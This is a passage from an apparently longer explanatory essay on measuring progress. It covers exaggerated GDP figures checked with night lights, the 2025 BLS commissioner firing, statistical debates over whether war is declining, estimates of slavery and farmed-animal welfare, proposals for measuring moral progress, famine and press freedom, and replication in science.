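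The efficiency scores come from the Enterprise Surveys, so a government cannot raise them just by rewriting a law. But the other two areas still rely on expert questionnaires, which leaves governments some room to raise those scores with reforms that exist only on paper. The 2025 edition covered 101 economies, and the Bank planned to cover more in 2026.

### Checking growth from space

Governments have an even stronger interest in their GDP figures. Martinez (2022) tested official growth figures against satellite records of light at night in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* As an economy grows, people usually light more homes, shops and roads. If governments report honestly, the same increase in light should go with about the same increase in reported GDP in every country, after accounting for other differences between them.

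In simplified form, the test depends on two relationships, where β is the amount of real growth that goes with each 1% increase in light and σ is the degree of exaggeration:

real growth = β × growth in light

reported growth = (1 + σ) × real growth.

We can't observe real growth or σ directly, but we can estimate σ by comparing countries. Suppose a 10% increase in light goes with reported growth of 3% in democracies and 4.05% in autocracies. If the democracies report honestly, β is 0.3 and the autocracies are multiplying their growth by 4.05/3, or 1.35, so σ is 35%. Martinez estimates roughly the same σ from real data, using Freedom House's scores to measure how autocratic each country is.

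An exaggeration of 35% turns actual growth of 4% into reported growth of 5.4%. After 20 years at those rates, the economy would appear about 31% larger than it was. The error would also carry over into other measures. If the country in the earlier HDI example overstated its income of $20,000 by 31%, its score would rise from 0.788 to 0.801, moving it into the "very high" category.

Autocracies may differ from democracies in other ways that affect how much light goes with a given amount of growth. In an April 2018 draft of Martinez's study, differences in economic structure, urbanization, electrification and the capacity of statistical offices did not explain the gap. The gap widens in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country becomes ineligible for foreign aid. Governments have less reason to make their countries look rich while they still hope for aid. This timing is even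 harder to explain without falsified figures, because there is no obvious reason for the ordinary relationship between light and output to change at the same moments.

Still, growth in oil revenue or banking may add a lot of income but little light, and statistical adjustments may not capture every such difference. Official figures can also be wrong without anyone lying. *GDP Growth Rates* notes that the World Bank may use a forecast when a country's accounts are late, and that economists disagree about which series to use. Such errors would explain the result only if they inflated growth more in autocracies than elsewhere.

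The comparison also uses democracies as an honest baseline, but their figures are not always honest. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* cites Greece's debt figures and Argentina's inflation figures as examples of manipulation in relatively democratic countries. If democracies also exaggerate growth, Martinez has measured only how much more autocracies exaggerate it. The 35% figure is also an average, so it cannot show that a particular government lied in a particular year.

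The test was possible because light has a separate *evidence channel*, the route by which a fact reaches a measure. GDP figures pass through offices that answer to the government, whereas satellites photograph every country whether or not its rulers approve. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* recalls an extreme case in which the Soviet authorities executed officials in charge of the 1937 census because the results were unwelcome. Nobody outside the Soviet state could repeat the count.

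Satellites can check only what is visible from above, which excludes torture and most of what people learn at school. Their data could also become less independent of governments as it is used more. If lenders began to correct GDP figures with night lights, a government would have a reason to put up street lamps on empty roads, though this would cost more than changing a number.

### The dismissal of the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics

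Most economic statistics can't be checked against an outside source such as satellite data, so people depend on the independence of the offices that produce them. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by nearly 260,000 in total. Hours later, President Donald Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, who was in the second year of a four-year term.

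Trump said the numbers were "rigged" to make him and the Republicans look bad, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. He also accused McEntarfer of manipulating figures to help Kamala Harris before the 2024 election.

The available evidence does not support the charge. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) explains that the commissioner has no role in producing the jobs estimates and does not see them until shortly before their release. Revisions are routine because some employers return their survey forms late. In this case, according to Axios' *Trump firing of BLS head imperils trust in economic data* (2025), Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller had warned of large downward revisions two weeks earlier, and anyone following a quarterly count based on state employment data could have expected them.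 Econbrowser's *What Other BLS Commissioners Should've Been Fired but Weren't* (2025) points out that revisions were comparable, relative to total employment, under six earlier commissioners, including William Beach, whom Trump did not fire.

William Wiatrowski, a longtime BLS official, took over as acting commissioner and told staff their mission was unchanged. The first jobs report under his leadership was worse for the president, with only 22,000 jobs added in August.

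That figure is some evidence that the staff went on reporting what they found. They also had better protection than the Doing Business team. BLS relies largely on career civil servants following established procedures, and its commissioner plays no part in producing the estimates, whereas senior managers at the World Bank could have a finished ranking reopened. But one report under an experienced insider does not show how the bureau would do under a commissioner chosen for loyalty, who could change its methods or replace its senior staff. Even if nobody alters a number, the dismissal could do harm by giving people more reason to wonder, when a good figure comes out, whether the staff were afraid to publish a bad one. This harm is harder to see than the gap left when the United States cancelled the household surveys behind the MPI, because the figures keep appearing.

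## Measuring moral progress across centuries

Most of the statistics described so far cover a few decades, but judging whether humanity has improved morally requires looking much further back, to times when nobody surveyed households or kept reliable counts of the dead. *Moral progress* here means an improvement in how people treat one another and, on many views, in how they treat animals. The term describes a direction of change, and as the Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress?* points out, people can regard votes for women as a great improvement and still criticize the inequalities that remain.

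### Homicide and war deaths

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that nearly every kind of violence has declined. Homicide is his strongest case. The philosophers Buchanan and Powell wrote in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that European homicide rates had fallen about fiftyfold since 1450. With a fall of that size, a town of 10,000 people that once had five murders a year would now have one every ten years.

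National Geographic's *Study Challenges Theory Modern Nations Are Less Warlike* reports that Pinker measures war mainly by deaths as a share of population, which lets him compare societies of very different sizes across thousands of years. By some estimates, the Thirty Years War of 1618–48 killed 20% of Europe's people through violence, hunger and disease, while the First World War killed about 5%. Pinker also points to the "long peace" since 1945, a period with fewer large wars than the decades before it.

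The evidence on homicide is firmer than the evidence on war. A murderer usually kills one person, so no single crime can change a country's rate much, and a few decades of records contain many cases. Most wars are small, but a handful are so large that they dominate any average.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) explains this with an analogy. Suppose Americans' heights varied as much as the sizes of wars do, with the average still about 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be only 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in random order would record tiny heights for a long time and might conclude that Americans were shrinking, until they measured a giant.

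Clauset finds that the sizes of the larger wars fit a *power law*, in which the probability of a war with x battle deaths is proportional to

x^(−α), with α about 1.53.

If the chance that a war kills at least x people falls as x^(−0.53), wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. Without an upper limit, such a distribution would have an infinite average, but no war can kill more people than exist. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) builds this limit into its model and estimates that the true average death toll of major conflicts is roughly two to three times the average in the historical record, because the record is too short to include the worst wars that could happen.

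### Why a short peace is weak evidence

Cirillo and Taleb collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 that killed more than 3,000 people each. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average. If they arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of going t years without one is

e^(−t/93),

which is 52% for 60 years. Six quiet decades are about as surprising as a coin landing heads. The peace would have to last about 280 years before its probability fell to 5%.

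The political scientist Bear Braumoeller made a similar argument about wars that engulf the whole international system. The Mershon Center's *An End to War?* reports that he counted about two per century over the past five hundred years, or a 2% chance each year. At that rate, the chance of 70 years without one is 0.98^70, or 24%. He concluded that peace would have to last about 150 years, when the chance falls to 5%, to establish a trend.

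Clauset used simulations to test whether the long peace after the Second World War could be due to chance. His data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and he classed a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. In the simulations, he kept the dates of all 95 wars but gave each one a size drawn at random from the record, so that the typical size could not change over time. About 62% of these simulated histories contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the real one. The postwar pattern would have to continue for about a century after 2003 to be statistically distinguishable from chance.

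These results are strong evidence against treating the years since 1945 as proof that war is dying out, but much weaker evidence that nothing has changed. Large wars became half as frequent in Clauset's data, but the test would need another hundred years to detect a change of that size, so it could easily miss a real one. Clauset accepts that the underlying causes of war may have changed, though not dramatically. Cirillo and Taleb present their findings as contradicting the long peace, but they also write that the data are not evidence for or against a structural change. Their figures support only this more cautious conclusion.

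Other methods do find changes. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found that the pattern of deaths shifted around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and around the 1830s and 1994. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports some evidence of a decline from 1947. Cirillo, in *Forecasting* (2020), suspects that believers in the long peace chose its starting date after seeing when the killing subsided, like a marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. Fagan and colleagues partly avoid this problem by estimating the dates from the data.

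In *Only the Dead* (2019), Braumoeller reports that the typical rate at which countries started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide*, 2019). But he found no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate. He estimates that a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths has about a 2% chance of becoming as devastating to the combatants as the First World War (Mershon Center, *What’s preventing the next world war?*, 2019).

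A review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) objects that Braumoeller attacked a claim Pinker had not made, that of a steady decline over centuries. Pinker describes a jagged and reversible decline, mostly after 1945. This makes his thesis more plausible but harder to test, since a jagged decline is hard to distinguish from luck for a long time. In *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, published in July 2020, the political scientist Reiter (2020) noted that the world had gone 17 years without a war between states, with the arguable exception of Russia's conflict with Ukraine. He thought no comparable peace had occurred since before Napoleon, and that Pinker might yet prove right. Less than two years later, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

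### What to divide the deaths by

Judgments about war also depend on whether researchers use total deaths or deaths as a share of population. Researchers can use Cirillo and Taleb's data to compare the Second World War with the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China.

| | An Lushan rebellion, 755–763 | Second World War, 1939–45 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated deaths | 13 million | 73 million |
| World population at the time | 240 million | 2.3 billion |
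| Share of the world killed | 5.4% | 3.2% |
| Equivalent in the 2015 population | 390 million | 228 million |

The Second World War killed more than five times as many people as China's An Lushan Rebellion in the eighth century, but the rebellion killed a larger share of the world's population. The rebellion's death toll is very uncertain, however. Historians long based it on a drop in China's tax census, which may partly reflect a loss of tax collectors. Cirillo and Taleb think the true toll could be ten times smaller, which would reduce the share to about 0.5%. Historians also tend to group many separate campaigns under one name, such as the Mongol invasions, which makes early wars look larger than they were.

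War deaths as a share of population measure the danger an average person faced better than total deaths do, but each death doesn't matter less because more people are alive. Cirillo and Taleb quote Robert Epstein, who asked whether Pinker would be satisfied if "a mere two million people" died in war in a year when the world had nine billion. Clauset adds that dividing by population assumes that wars naturally grow with population, and he sees little evidence that they do. Because the population has grown so fast, dividing by it nearly always produces a decline.

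To test whether governments have become more peaceful, Braumoeller counted how often countries used force against each other, and found a steady increase after the First World War. But the number of countries also grew. When he divided by the number of pairs with a realistic reason to fight, which excludes pairs like Bolivia and Botswana, he found essentially no change in 200 years. Dividing by all possible pairs would be misleading. Fifty countries form 1,225 pairs and 200 countries form 19,900, so the rate per pair would fall sharply even if each country fought as often as before.

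### Slavery in law and in practice

Slavery was normal for thousands of years, but no country now legally recognizes the ownership of people. Philosophers who disagree about much else tend to accept abolition as moral progress. Legal abolition is easy to date, so a measure based on laws would show a steep improvement over roughly the past two centuries.

The abolition of slavery is a less clear sign of progress when measured by the number of people affected. International estimates suggest that tens of millions of people are still in forced labour or similar conditions. Abolition still matters, because an employer who locks up workers today cannot sell them at a public market, claim ownership of their children or ask a court to return those who escape. But the law alone does not show how many people it protects.

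The estimates are much less certain than the dates of the laws. Researchers can ask a sample of households whether any member has had to work under threat, then apply the rate to the whole population. Suppose a survey of 10,000 people finds 20 cases. In a country of 50 million, this implies 100,000 victims, but sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 60,000 to 155,000. Interviewers would also miss workers held in factories or on fishing boats. For countries without a survey, researchers have to borrow rates from places they consider similar, and critics can reasonably dispute each choice.

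Estimates of slavery also depend on how it is defined. A total that includes forced marriage will be higher than one that covers only forced labour, and people disagree about when debt or prison work counts. A higher later estimate may mean that conditions have worsened or that researchers have widened the category, as human rights monitors may have done with torture. Anyone who says there are more slaves now than ever is probably comparing this broad modern category with people who were legally property. The claim also relies on counting slaves in total rather than as a share of the population. Tens of millions of people could exceed the number enslaved at some earlier dates and still be less than 1% of today's population.

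Buchanan and Powell add that a measure of progress should consider the harm involved in achieving a change. They contrast abolition in the British Empire, which they say happened without bloodshed, with abolition in the United States, which came only through a civil war that killed around 700,000 combatants. They overstate the contrast, because colonial authorities killed hundreds of enslaved people while suppressing a revolt in Jamaica in 1831–32, shortly before Parliament voted for abolition. But they are right that such harm should be considered, and a list of abolition dates would leave it out.

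### How farmed animals can reverse the verdict

In sixteenth-century Paris, people burned cats alive as public entertainment. Buchanan and Powell count the rejection of such cruelty, including bear-baiting and cockfighting, as moral progress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people in Western societies now believe that animals' interests matter and find factory farming hard to justify, yet most still buy its products. A survey of attitudes would therefore show more improvement than a record of behavior.

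The growth in the number of farmed animals is evidence against moral progress. People now slaughter tens of billions of land animals a year, several for every person alive. Most are chickens, and many of the animals spend their lives in crowded sheds. No preindustrial society could have raised animals on this scale.

An invented village shows how this could change an overall judgement. At first it has 100 people with an average wellbeing of 4 and 50 hens whose lives are neither good nor bad, at 0. Later it has 100 people at 7 and a shed of 1,000 hens at −1. If w is the weight of a hen's wellbeing relative to a person's, the total changes by

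100 × (7 − 4) − 1,000 × w = 300 − 1,000w.

Life in the village has improved overall if w is below 0.3 and worsened if w is above 0.3. The HDI, the MPI and the wellbeing surveys give animals no weight (w = 0), so the hens don't affect their results.

Nobody knows the right value of w, and the −1 is just as open to dispute. Someone who thinks the hens' lives are worth living would count the larger flock as a gain. But even a small weight matters when there are many animals. With 100,000 hens in the shed, a weight of 0.003 would be enough to reverse the verdict. Anyone who claims that the world has become morally better overall therefore has to take a position on animals, even if only by leaving them out.

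### Three proposals for a general measure

In *A Working Definition of Moral Progress* (2017), Jeremy Evans proposes using a population's average welfare as a proxy for moral progress, without claiming that the two are the same thing. He compares this to the way philosophers who deny that pain is just a state of the brain still trust anaesthetics, because pain and brain states reliably go together. Evans recommends measuring welfare with a combination of people's own reports and objective figures such as health and education.

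His evidence is that happier people tend to be more generous, trusting and helpful, and that happier countries tend to have less corruption and fewer human rights violations. Several moral theories could therefore accept the proxy. A utilitarian values happiness directly. An Aristotelian thinks people flourish by living virtuously. A follower of Kant cares whether institutions respect people as ends in themselves, and happier populations seem more inclined to maintain such institutions.

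One objection is that average welfare can rise while some people suffer more. Suppose 90 free people have a welfare of 7 and 10 enslaved people have a welfare of 2, for an average of 6.5. If the owners' harsher treatment raises the welfare of the free to 8 and lowers that of the enslaved to 0, the average rises to 7.2. Evans replies that such cases are unlikely, because extra resources do less for people who already have plenty, and because populations with higher welfare tend to have fewer exploitative institutions. That correlation may hold in modern countries, but psychologists have measured welfare with surveys only since the 1950s, so nobody has tested it in a society built on legal slavery. Evans also acknowledges that racial and gender equality improved in the United States over several decades in which happiness, by some measures, hardly changed.

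Dale Jamieson's index lists changes that any plausible account of moral progress should include, such as the end of slavery and respect for animals. *Slavery, Carbon, and Moral Progress* (Jamieson 2017) applies it to Britain's abolition of the Atlantic slave trade. The list is based on a definition of moral progress as the growing dominance of *agent-neutral* reasons, which is quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Morality's Progress*. Agent-neutral reasons apply to everybody, so a stranger's pain gives anyone who could relieve it a reason to do so.

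In *Is There Progress in Morality?* (2002), Jamieson adds that people can recognize progress without being able to rank every state of affairs. If one society has less slavery than another and is no worse in any other respect, it is better. If it has less slavery but farms many more animals, the index may not rank the two. Used this way, the index is a dashboard of separate measures, and it will often fail to settle the comparisons people most disagree about.

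Buchanan and Powell describe ten types of moral progress and reject any single criterion for it. People may reason better about morality or recognize the standing of those they used to exclude. They may come to condemn practices they once accepted, such as duelling and footbinding, or stop condemning harmless ones, such as interracial marriage and lending at interest. Moral progress in the fullest sense must involve people's moral capacities. If a change in the environment wiped out a deadly parasite, the world would be better but nobody would have improved morally.

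The table applies the three proposals to the same changes.

| Change | Evans's proxy | Jamieson's index | Buchanan and Powell's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| People commit fewer murders because they fear punishment | Progress, if welfare rises | A better outcome, though not on the list | An improvement, but not moral progress in the fullest sense |
| People stop condemning same-sex relationships | Progress, if welfare rises | Progress, because liberty grows | Progress |
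| People escape poverty and farm many more animals | Progress, if human welfare rises | A gain on poverty and a loss on animals | A gain and a loss, perhaps with no overall verdict |

The disagreement about motives matters because murder rates kept low only by fear of the police could rise again when a government collapses, whereas people who think murder is wrong would still have a reason not to kill. Buchanan and Powell think that many Europeans now reject killing for moral reasons, whatever first caused murder rates to fall. But nobody can survey the motives of people who lived in 1450. Evans's proxy is easier to measure, but it leaves out both motives and animals.

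Buchanan and Powell treat their list as provisional. They suggest, for instance, that dropping the norm against having children outside marriage might not be progress in an unjust society that gives poor single mothers no support. This caution is sensible, but it gives statisticians little they can measure.

### Whether any drift would look like progress

All these proposals rely on people's current values. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008) describes the resulting *circularity objection*. If people measure progress by how close a society's values are to their own, even random changes will look like progress towards the present.

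Suppose a society has six numbered moral rules, each of which permits or forbids some practice. Once a century, someone rolls a die and reverses the rule with that number. The rolls are 3, 5, 1, 5, 6 and 2.

| Year | Rule reversed | Rules shared with 2000 | Rules shared with 1400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 | None | 2 | 6 |
| 1500 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 1600 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1700 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1800 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
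| 1900 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 2000 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Looking at the same die rolls, a historian in 2000 would see one setback in 1600 followed by four centuries of improvement, while a visitor from 1400 would see nearly uninterrupted decline.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested counting how often moral changes reverse. In a long random series, about half the changes would undo earlier ones. If societies abolish slavery and rarely restore it, something other than chance is probably at work. The test needs a long record. Six die rolls, for example, are far too few, since chance would produce only one or two reversals on average. The test also shows only whether change has a direction, and conquest or growing wealth could push values steadily one way without making them better.

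According to the Blog of the APA, majorities in recent international polls by YouGov and Ipsos thought the world was getting worse. These polls are poor evidence of moral decline, because respondents may be thinking of wars or prices, and they are more likely to compare the present with their youth than with 1450. A majority can also be wrong about a trend, which is one reason to use homicide records as well as opinions about homicide.

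### Replies to the circularity objection

One solution is to use standards that are not specific to the present. Utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists disagree about why slavery is wrong, but all their theories condemn it. The Blog of the APA also describes research by Oliver Curry and by Shalom Schwartz, which found that people in very different cultures value fairness, security, reciprocity and care for their families. A historian could judge the six rules by how well they serve these values, and the method would no longer guarantee that the results improve towards the year 2000.

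Judging progress by standards that many moral views share works best for broad goods such as safety, because views on more specific questions can differ widely. In a 2020 survey by the Pew Research Center, 94% of people in Sweden but 7% in Nigeria said that society should accept homosexuality. Moral theories are also less independent than their agreement suggests, because philosophers in similar universities developed many of them, and a theory that defended slavery would find few supporters there today.

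Another reply comes from the philosopher Nicholas Smyth, who argues that people make better moral judgements, as they make better scientific ones, when they are educated, secure and have good access to information. Support for personal freedom and equal treatment is higher in these conditions, which predict it better than a country's main religion or region does. Smyth does not assume that these values are correct, but he does assume that moral knowledge grows in the same conditions as scientific knowledge. A sceptic could deny this, since wealth might simply make people more tolerant, whether or not tolerance is right.

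Buchanan and Powell give a more specific reason to trust some judgements over others: great inequality distorts moral judgement. They retell Alexis de Tocqueville's story of an aristocratic Frenchwoman's affectionate letter to her daughter. In it she approved of the authorities breaking the leader of a local tax protest on the wheel and hanging thirteen others, since this would discourage people from throwing stones into the governor's garden. Inequality can also create false evidence. If a society denies women all but the most basic schooling, it will see few educated women and may conclude that women cannot learn. People who have seen women become doctors have evidence their ancestors lacked, so their change of mind is unlikely to be random drift.

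The testimony of those who suffered under a practice is perhaps the most direct evidence that ending it was progress. Enslaved people ran away, revolted and described what their owners did to them, so their objection to slavery is not a modern value read into the past. Slavery's defenders mostly profited from it or held false beliefs about race. Gay people in Nigeria who risk prison or mob violence can likewise regard their own emancipation as progress, whatever the majority thinks.

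Historians have to weigh testimony by what each side stood to lose, because slaveholders also complained of injustice when they lost the people they called their property. Freedom from violence matters more than income from another person's labour. Most surviving records come from people who could write and whose papers someone kept. Testimony helps least with wrongs that victims have learned to accept or that nobody yet recognizes. Farmed animals cannot testify, but researchers can watch whether a hen leaves a crowded cage when someone opens the door.

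## Measuring a society's capacity to correct its mistakes

Records of homicide, war and slavery can show that people have given up some old wrongs, but not how many unrecognized wrongs remain. An alternative is to measure *correctability*, a society's capacity to notice, admit and fix its mistakes. Suppose two towns have equally dirty water today. If only one town's residents test the water, publish the results and can vote out the council, that town will probably have the cleaner water in ten years.

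### The case for expecting hidden wrongs

Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that Western societies are probably committing some great wrong without knowing it, on a scale comparable to victimizing a million people a year. His first argument is that nearly every other society has had serious moral blind spots. The Romans owned slaves and crucified people, yet they considered themselves civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice. Williams's parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. He thinks it would be naive to assume that his generation is the first to get everything right.

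His second argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. A society might be mistaken about whether animals or fetuses matter morally, how many people it should imprison, or what it owes to the poor in other countries. Suppose someone is 95% confident that each of 15 practices is not a moral catastrophe. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.95^15 = 46%.

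This figure depends heavily on the assumption that the 15 possible mistakes are independent. The chance of having made none would be only 25% if they were mutually exclusive, and 95% if making one meant making them all. Williams points out that some exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. But others probably go together, since someone who is wrong about the moral importance of pigs may well be wrong about chickens too.

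The first argument also judges past societies by present values, so it is open to the circularity objection to moral progress. That objection is little comfort, because if present values are a poor guide to the past, they are probably unreliable for judging the present too.

A society cannot guard separately against each wrong it might commit, because avoiding one can mean committing another. For example, a country that fights fewer wars may fail to rescue people from a tyrant. Williams therefore recommends preparing for a mistake that nobody has identified yet, partly by helping knowledge spread. A philosopher may know that conscious animals deserve protection, a scientist that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer how to make a safer fishing net, but dolphins will still drown in nets unless this knowledge reaches the fishermen or the legislature.

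The other part is keeping the ability to change course. Williams wants societies to save money for moral emergencies and to avoid laws that are hard to repeal. He cites the Corwin Amendment as an example of what not to do. The US Congress passed it in 1861 to try to prevent a civil war. If the states had ratified it, the federal government could never have abolished slavery.

### MacAskill's viatopia

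The philosopher William MacAskill describes a similar aim in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), which defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He compares it to high ground, which lost hikers should climb to survey the land even if they don't yet know where they will go. MacAskill distrusts blueprints for a perfect society because so many past utopias now look appalling. But he thinks solving urgent problems one at a time will not be enough if companies build superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in every field, because many huge problems would then arise at once.

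His provisional list has ten conditions. He does not propose indicators for them, but some existing measures come close.

| Condition | Closest measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Material abundance | Household income; deprivation counts | Old or missing surveys |
| Scientific knowledge and technology | Research results that hold up when repeated | Useful knowledge is hard to count |
| Ability to avoid war and other destructive competition | Conflict deaths; compliance with treaties | A quiet period may be luck |
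| Ability to gain from trade | Trade volumes and barriers | Shows trade, not who gains |
| Very low risk of catastrophe | Experts' forecasts | Few past cases to check them against |
| Many futures still possible | Irreversible losses, such as extinctions | Nobody can list the possible futures |
| People able and willing to reflect on their values | Schooling; surveys | Schooling may discourage doubt |
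| Debate in which better arguments win | How fast people drop refuted claims | Moral claims are hard to refute |
| Decisions that help people realize what they value | Accountability scores; satisfaction surveys | Adaptive preferences |
| Enough stability to protect these arrangements | Peaceful transfers of power | Bad arrangements can be stable too |

Statisticians can best measure conditions such as abundance and trade, which other indices already cover. The conditions that most distinguish viatopia from ordinary prosperity are harder to measure. For example, a safe decade is weak evidence that catastrophic risk is low, because the safety could easily be luck, as could the long peace since 1945.

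Two of the conditions also conflict with each other. The Corwin Amendment would have made American law more stable by preventing Congress from ever abolishing slavery.

### Famine and the free press

Famine is a useful test of whether a society can correct its mistakes, because almost everyone agrees it is bad and a capable government can usually stop it. Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, claims that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He reasons that newspapers report hunger, opposition parties blame the government, and ministers who want to win the next election send help, for example by creating paid work so that the poorest can afford food. In China, nearly 30 million people died in the famine of 1958–61 while the government kept its disastrous policies for three years, with no opposition in parliament and no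 free press to criticize them. India had a famine under British rule in 1943, but Sen says famines disappeared there once it had multiparty democracy.

Critics have found several apparent exceptions to Sen's claim. Myhrvold-Hanssen's *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (2003) cites the 1966–67 famine in the Indian state of Bihar and objects that Sen's argument relies partly on untested assumptions about human motivation. Sen lists India in 1973 among the successes, but Alex de Waal's *Famine in the Dark* (World Peace Foundation, 2025) counts a famine in Maharashtra that year. Other cases include southern Sudan in 1988 and Niger in 2005.

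In Malawi's famine of 2002, the country's leaders had noticed the problem but lacked the means to fix it. Floods had cut the maize harvest by about 30%. According to *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (Rubin, 2008), estimates of the deaths range from a few hundred to 85,000, and the evidence points to at least thousands. Yet Malawi had held elections in 1999 that international observers considered substantially free and fair, and its press was freer than most in the region. In one survey, 43% of people had never got news from newspapers, and the government controlled the only nationwide radio stations, but Rubin finds that food was already high on the political agenda. He blames a weak government that depended on foreign aid and had fallen out with its donors.

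Sen could reply that such famines were not "substantial", or that the countries were not proper democracies. *Democracies and Famines* (2016) quotes another version of his claim, which applies only to a "functioning multiparty democracy". If a famine counts as evidence that a democracy is not functioning, no famine could disprove the claim. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) also raises the suspicion that Sen framed the claim to rule out counterexamples, and argues that by his apparent criterion Zimbabwe would still have counted as a democracy in 2005.

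It is easier to test whether famines are rarer where expression is freer. De Waal compares famines with V-Dem's scores for freedom of expression and finds that very few occur in countries that score above their regional average. Apart from southern Sudan, the famines he finds in freer countries killed fewer than 100,000 people each. In most of the freer countries' famines, the government was too weak to act or the victims belonged to minorities with little political influence. Freer countries may also be richer or better run, so the comparison cannot show how much the press contributes. But censors also hide famines from researchers, which would make the relationship look weaker than it is.

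Besley and Burgess, in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, provide better evidence by comparing 16 states within one democracy, India, from 1958 to 1992. They examined how much food each state government distributed when harvests fell. In simplified form, their model is

food distributed = a + b × harvest + c × (harvest × newspaper circulation).

The last term shows whether governments respond more strongly to a bad harvest where more people read newspapers. The full model also allows for lasting differences between states and for events that affected all of India in the same year.

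A 10% fall in food production was associated with a 1% rise in public food distribution where newspaper circulation was at the median, and a 2.28% rise where it was at the 75th percentile. Relief spending after floods also rose more where circulation was higher, and governments responded more where more people voted.

The effect came from newspapers in regional languages, while those in English and Hindi made no significant difference. Regional papers are more likely to cover local disasters and reach the people affected. The states' general level of development is a less likely explanation, because it should have produced an effect in all three groups. Besley and Burgess measured relief, though, not lives saved. Governments also distributed about 15% more food in election years and the years before them, which suggests that some of it followed the electoral calendar instead of need.

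Sen himself says famine is in many ways the easiest case to analyse. Starving crowds make news, and nobody defends famine in an election. A government might respond quickly to famine and still ignore chronic hunger, or a wrong that most voters do not recognize as one.

### How science treats its failed findings

Scientists are supposed to correct one another by *replication*, which means testing an earlier claim with new data. The largest recent effort is SCORE, a project involving 865 researchers and funded by the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026), a part of SCORE, tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. It found that 49.3% of the papers replicated by the usual standard of a statistically significant result in the same direction. The median effect, measured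 as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

This does not mean that half of the findings are false. The replicators judged success in 13 ways, and the success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) shows that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm conclusion. After combining the two and correcting for bias in the original, López-Nicolás still found some effect in 59% to 81% of the pairs, though its size was usually much closer to the replication's than to the original's.

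Other researchers cannot check a result if they lack the data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers that SCORE checked for data. Journals have since tightened their rules, but problems remain. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) covers 64 articles that a leading psychology journal published in 2024 and 2025. Independent teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of them from the authors' final datasets, but only 28.4% from the raw data.

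Science's capacity to correct its mistakes depends on what scientists do after a finding fails to replicate, and the evidence on this is discouraging. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined 80 papers from three replication projects. Papers that failed to replicate had about 153 more citations on average than those that succeeded, and the gap did not close after the failures became public. Only 12% of later papers that cited a failed finding mentioned the failure.

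Two studies of psychology found small declines in citations after failed replications. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* followed 98 articles and found that a failed replication reduced citations by 5% to 9%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) examined 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated an average decline of 14% over 14 years. Even if the larger estimate is right, a paper that fails to replicate still receives most of the citations it would otherwise have received.

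This happens partly because researchers don't know which studies have failed to replicate. Until recently, they might have had to search the supplementary files of more than 20 projects to find out. Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, in *Did you know this study was replicated?*, describe a library of over 2,100 pairs of original and replication studies, along with software that adds replications to researchers' reference lists. But many scientists already have doubts about a study before anyone tries to replicate it. In SCORE, groups of people correctly predicted whether a claim would replicate more than three quarters of the time. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. They also note that scientists cite papers much less after a journal retracts them, so a retraction seems to reduce citations more than a failed replication that readers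 have to find for themselves.

### Who can make a government answer

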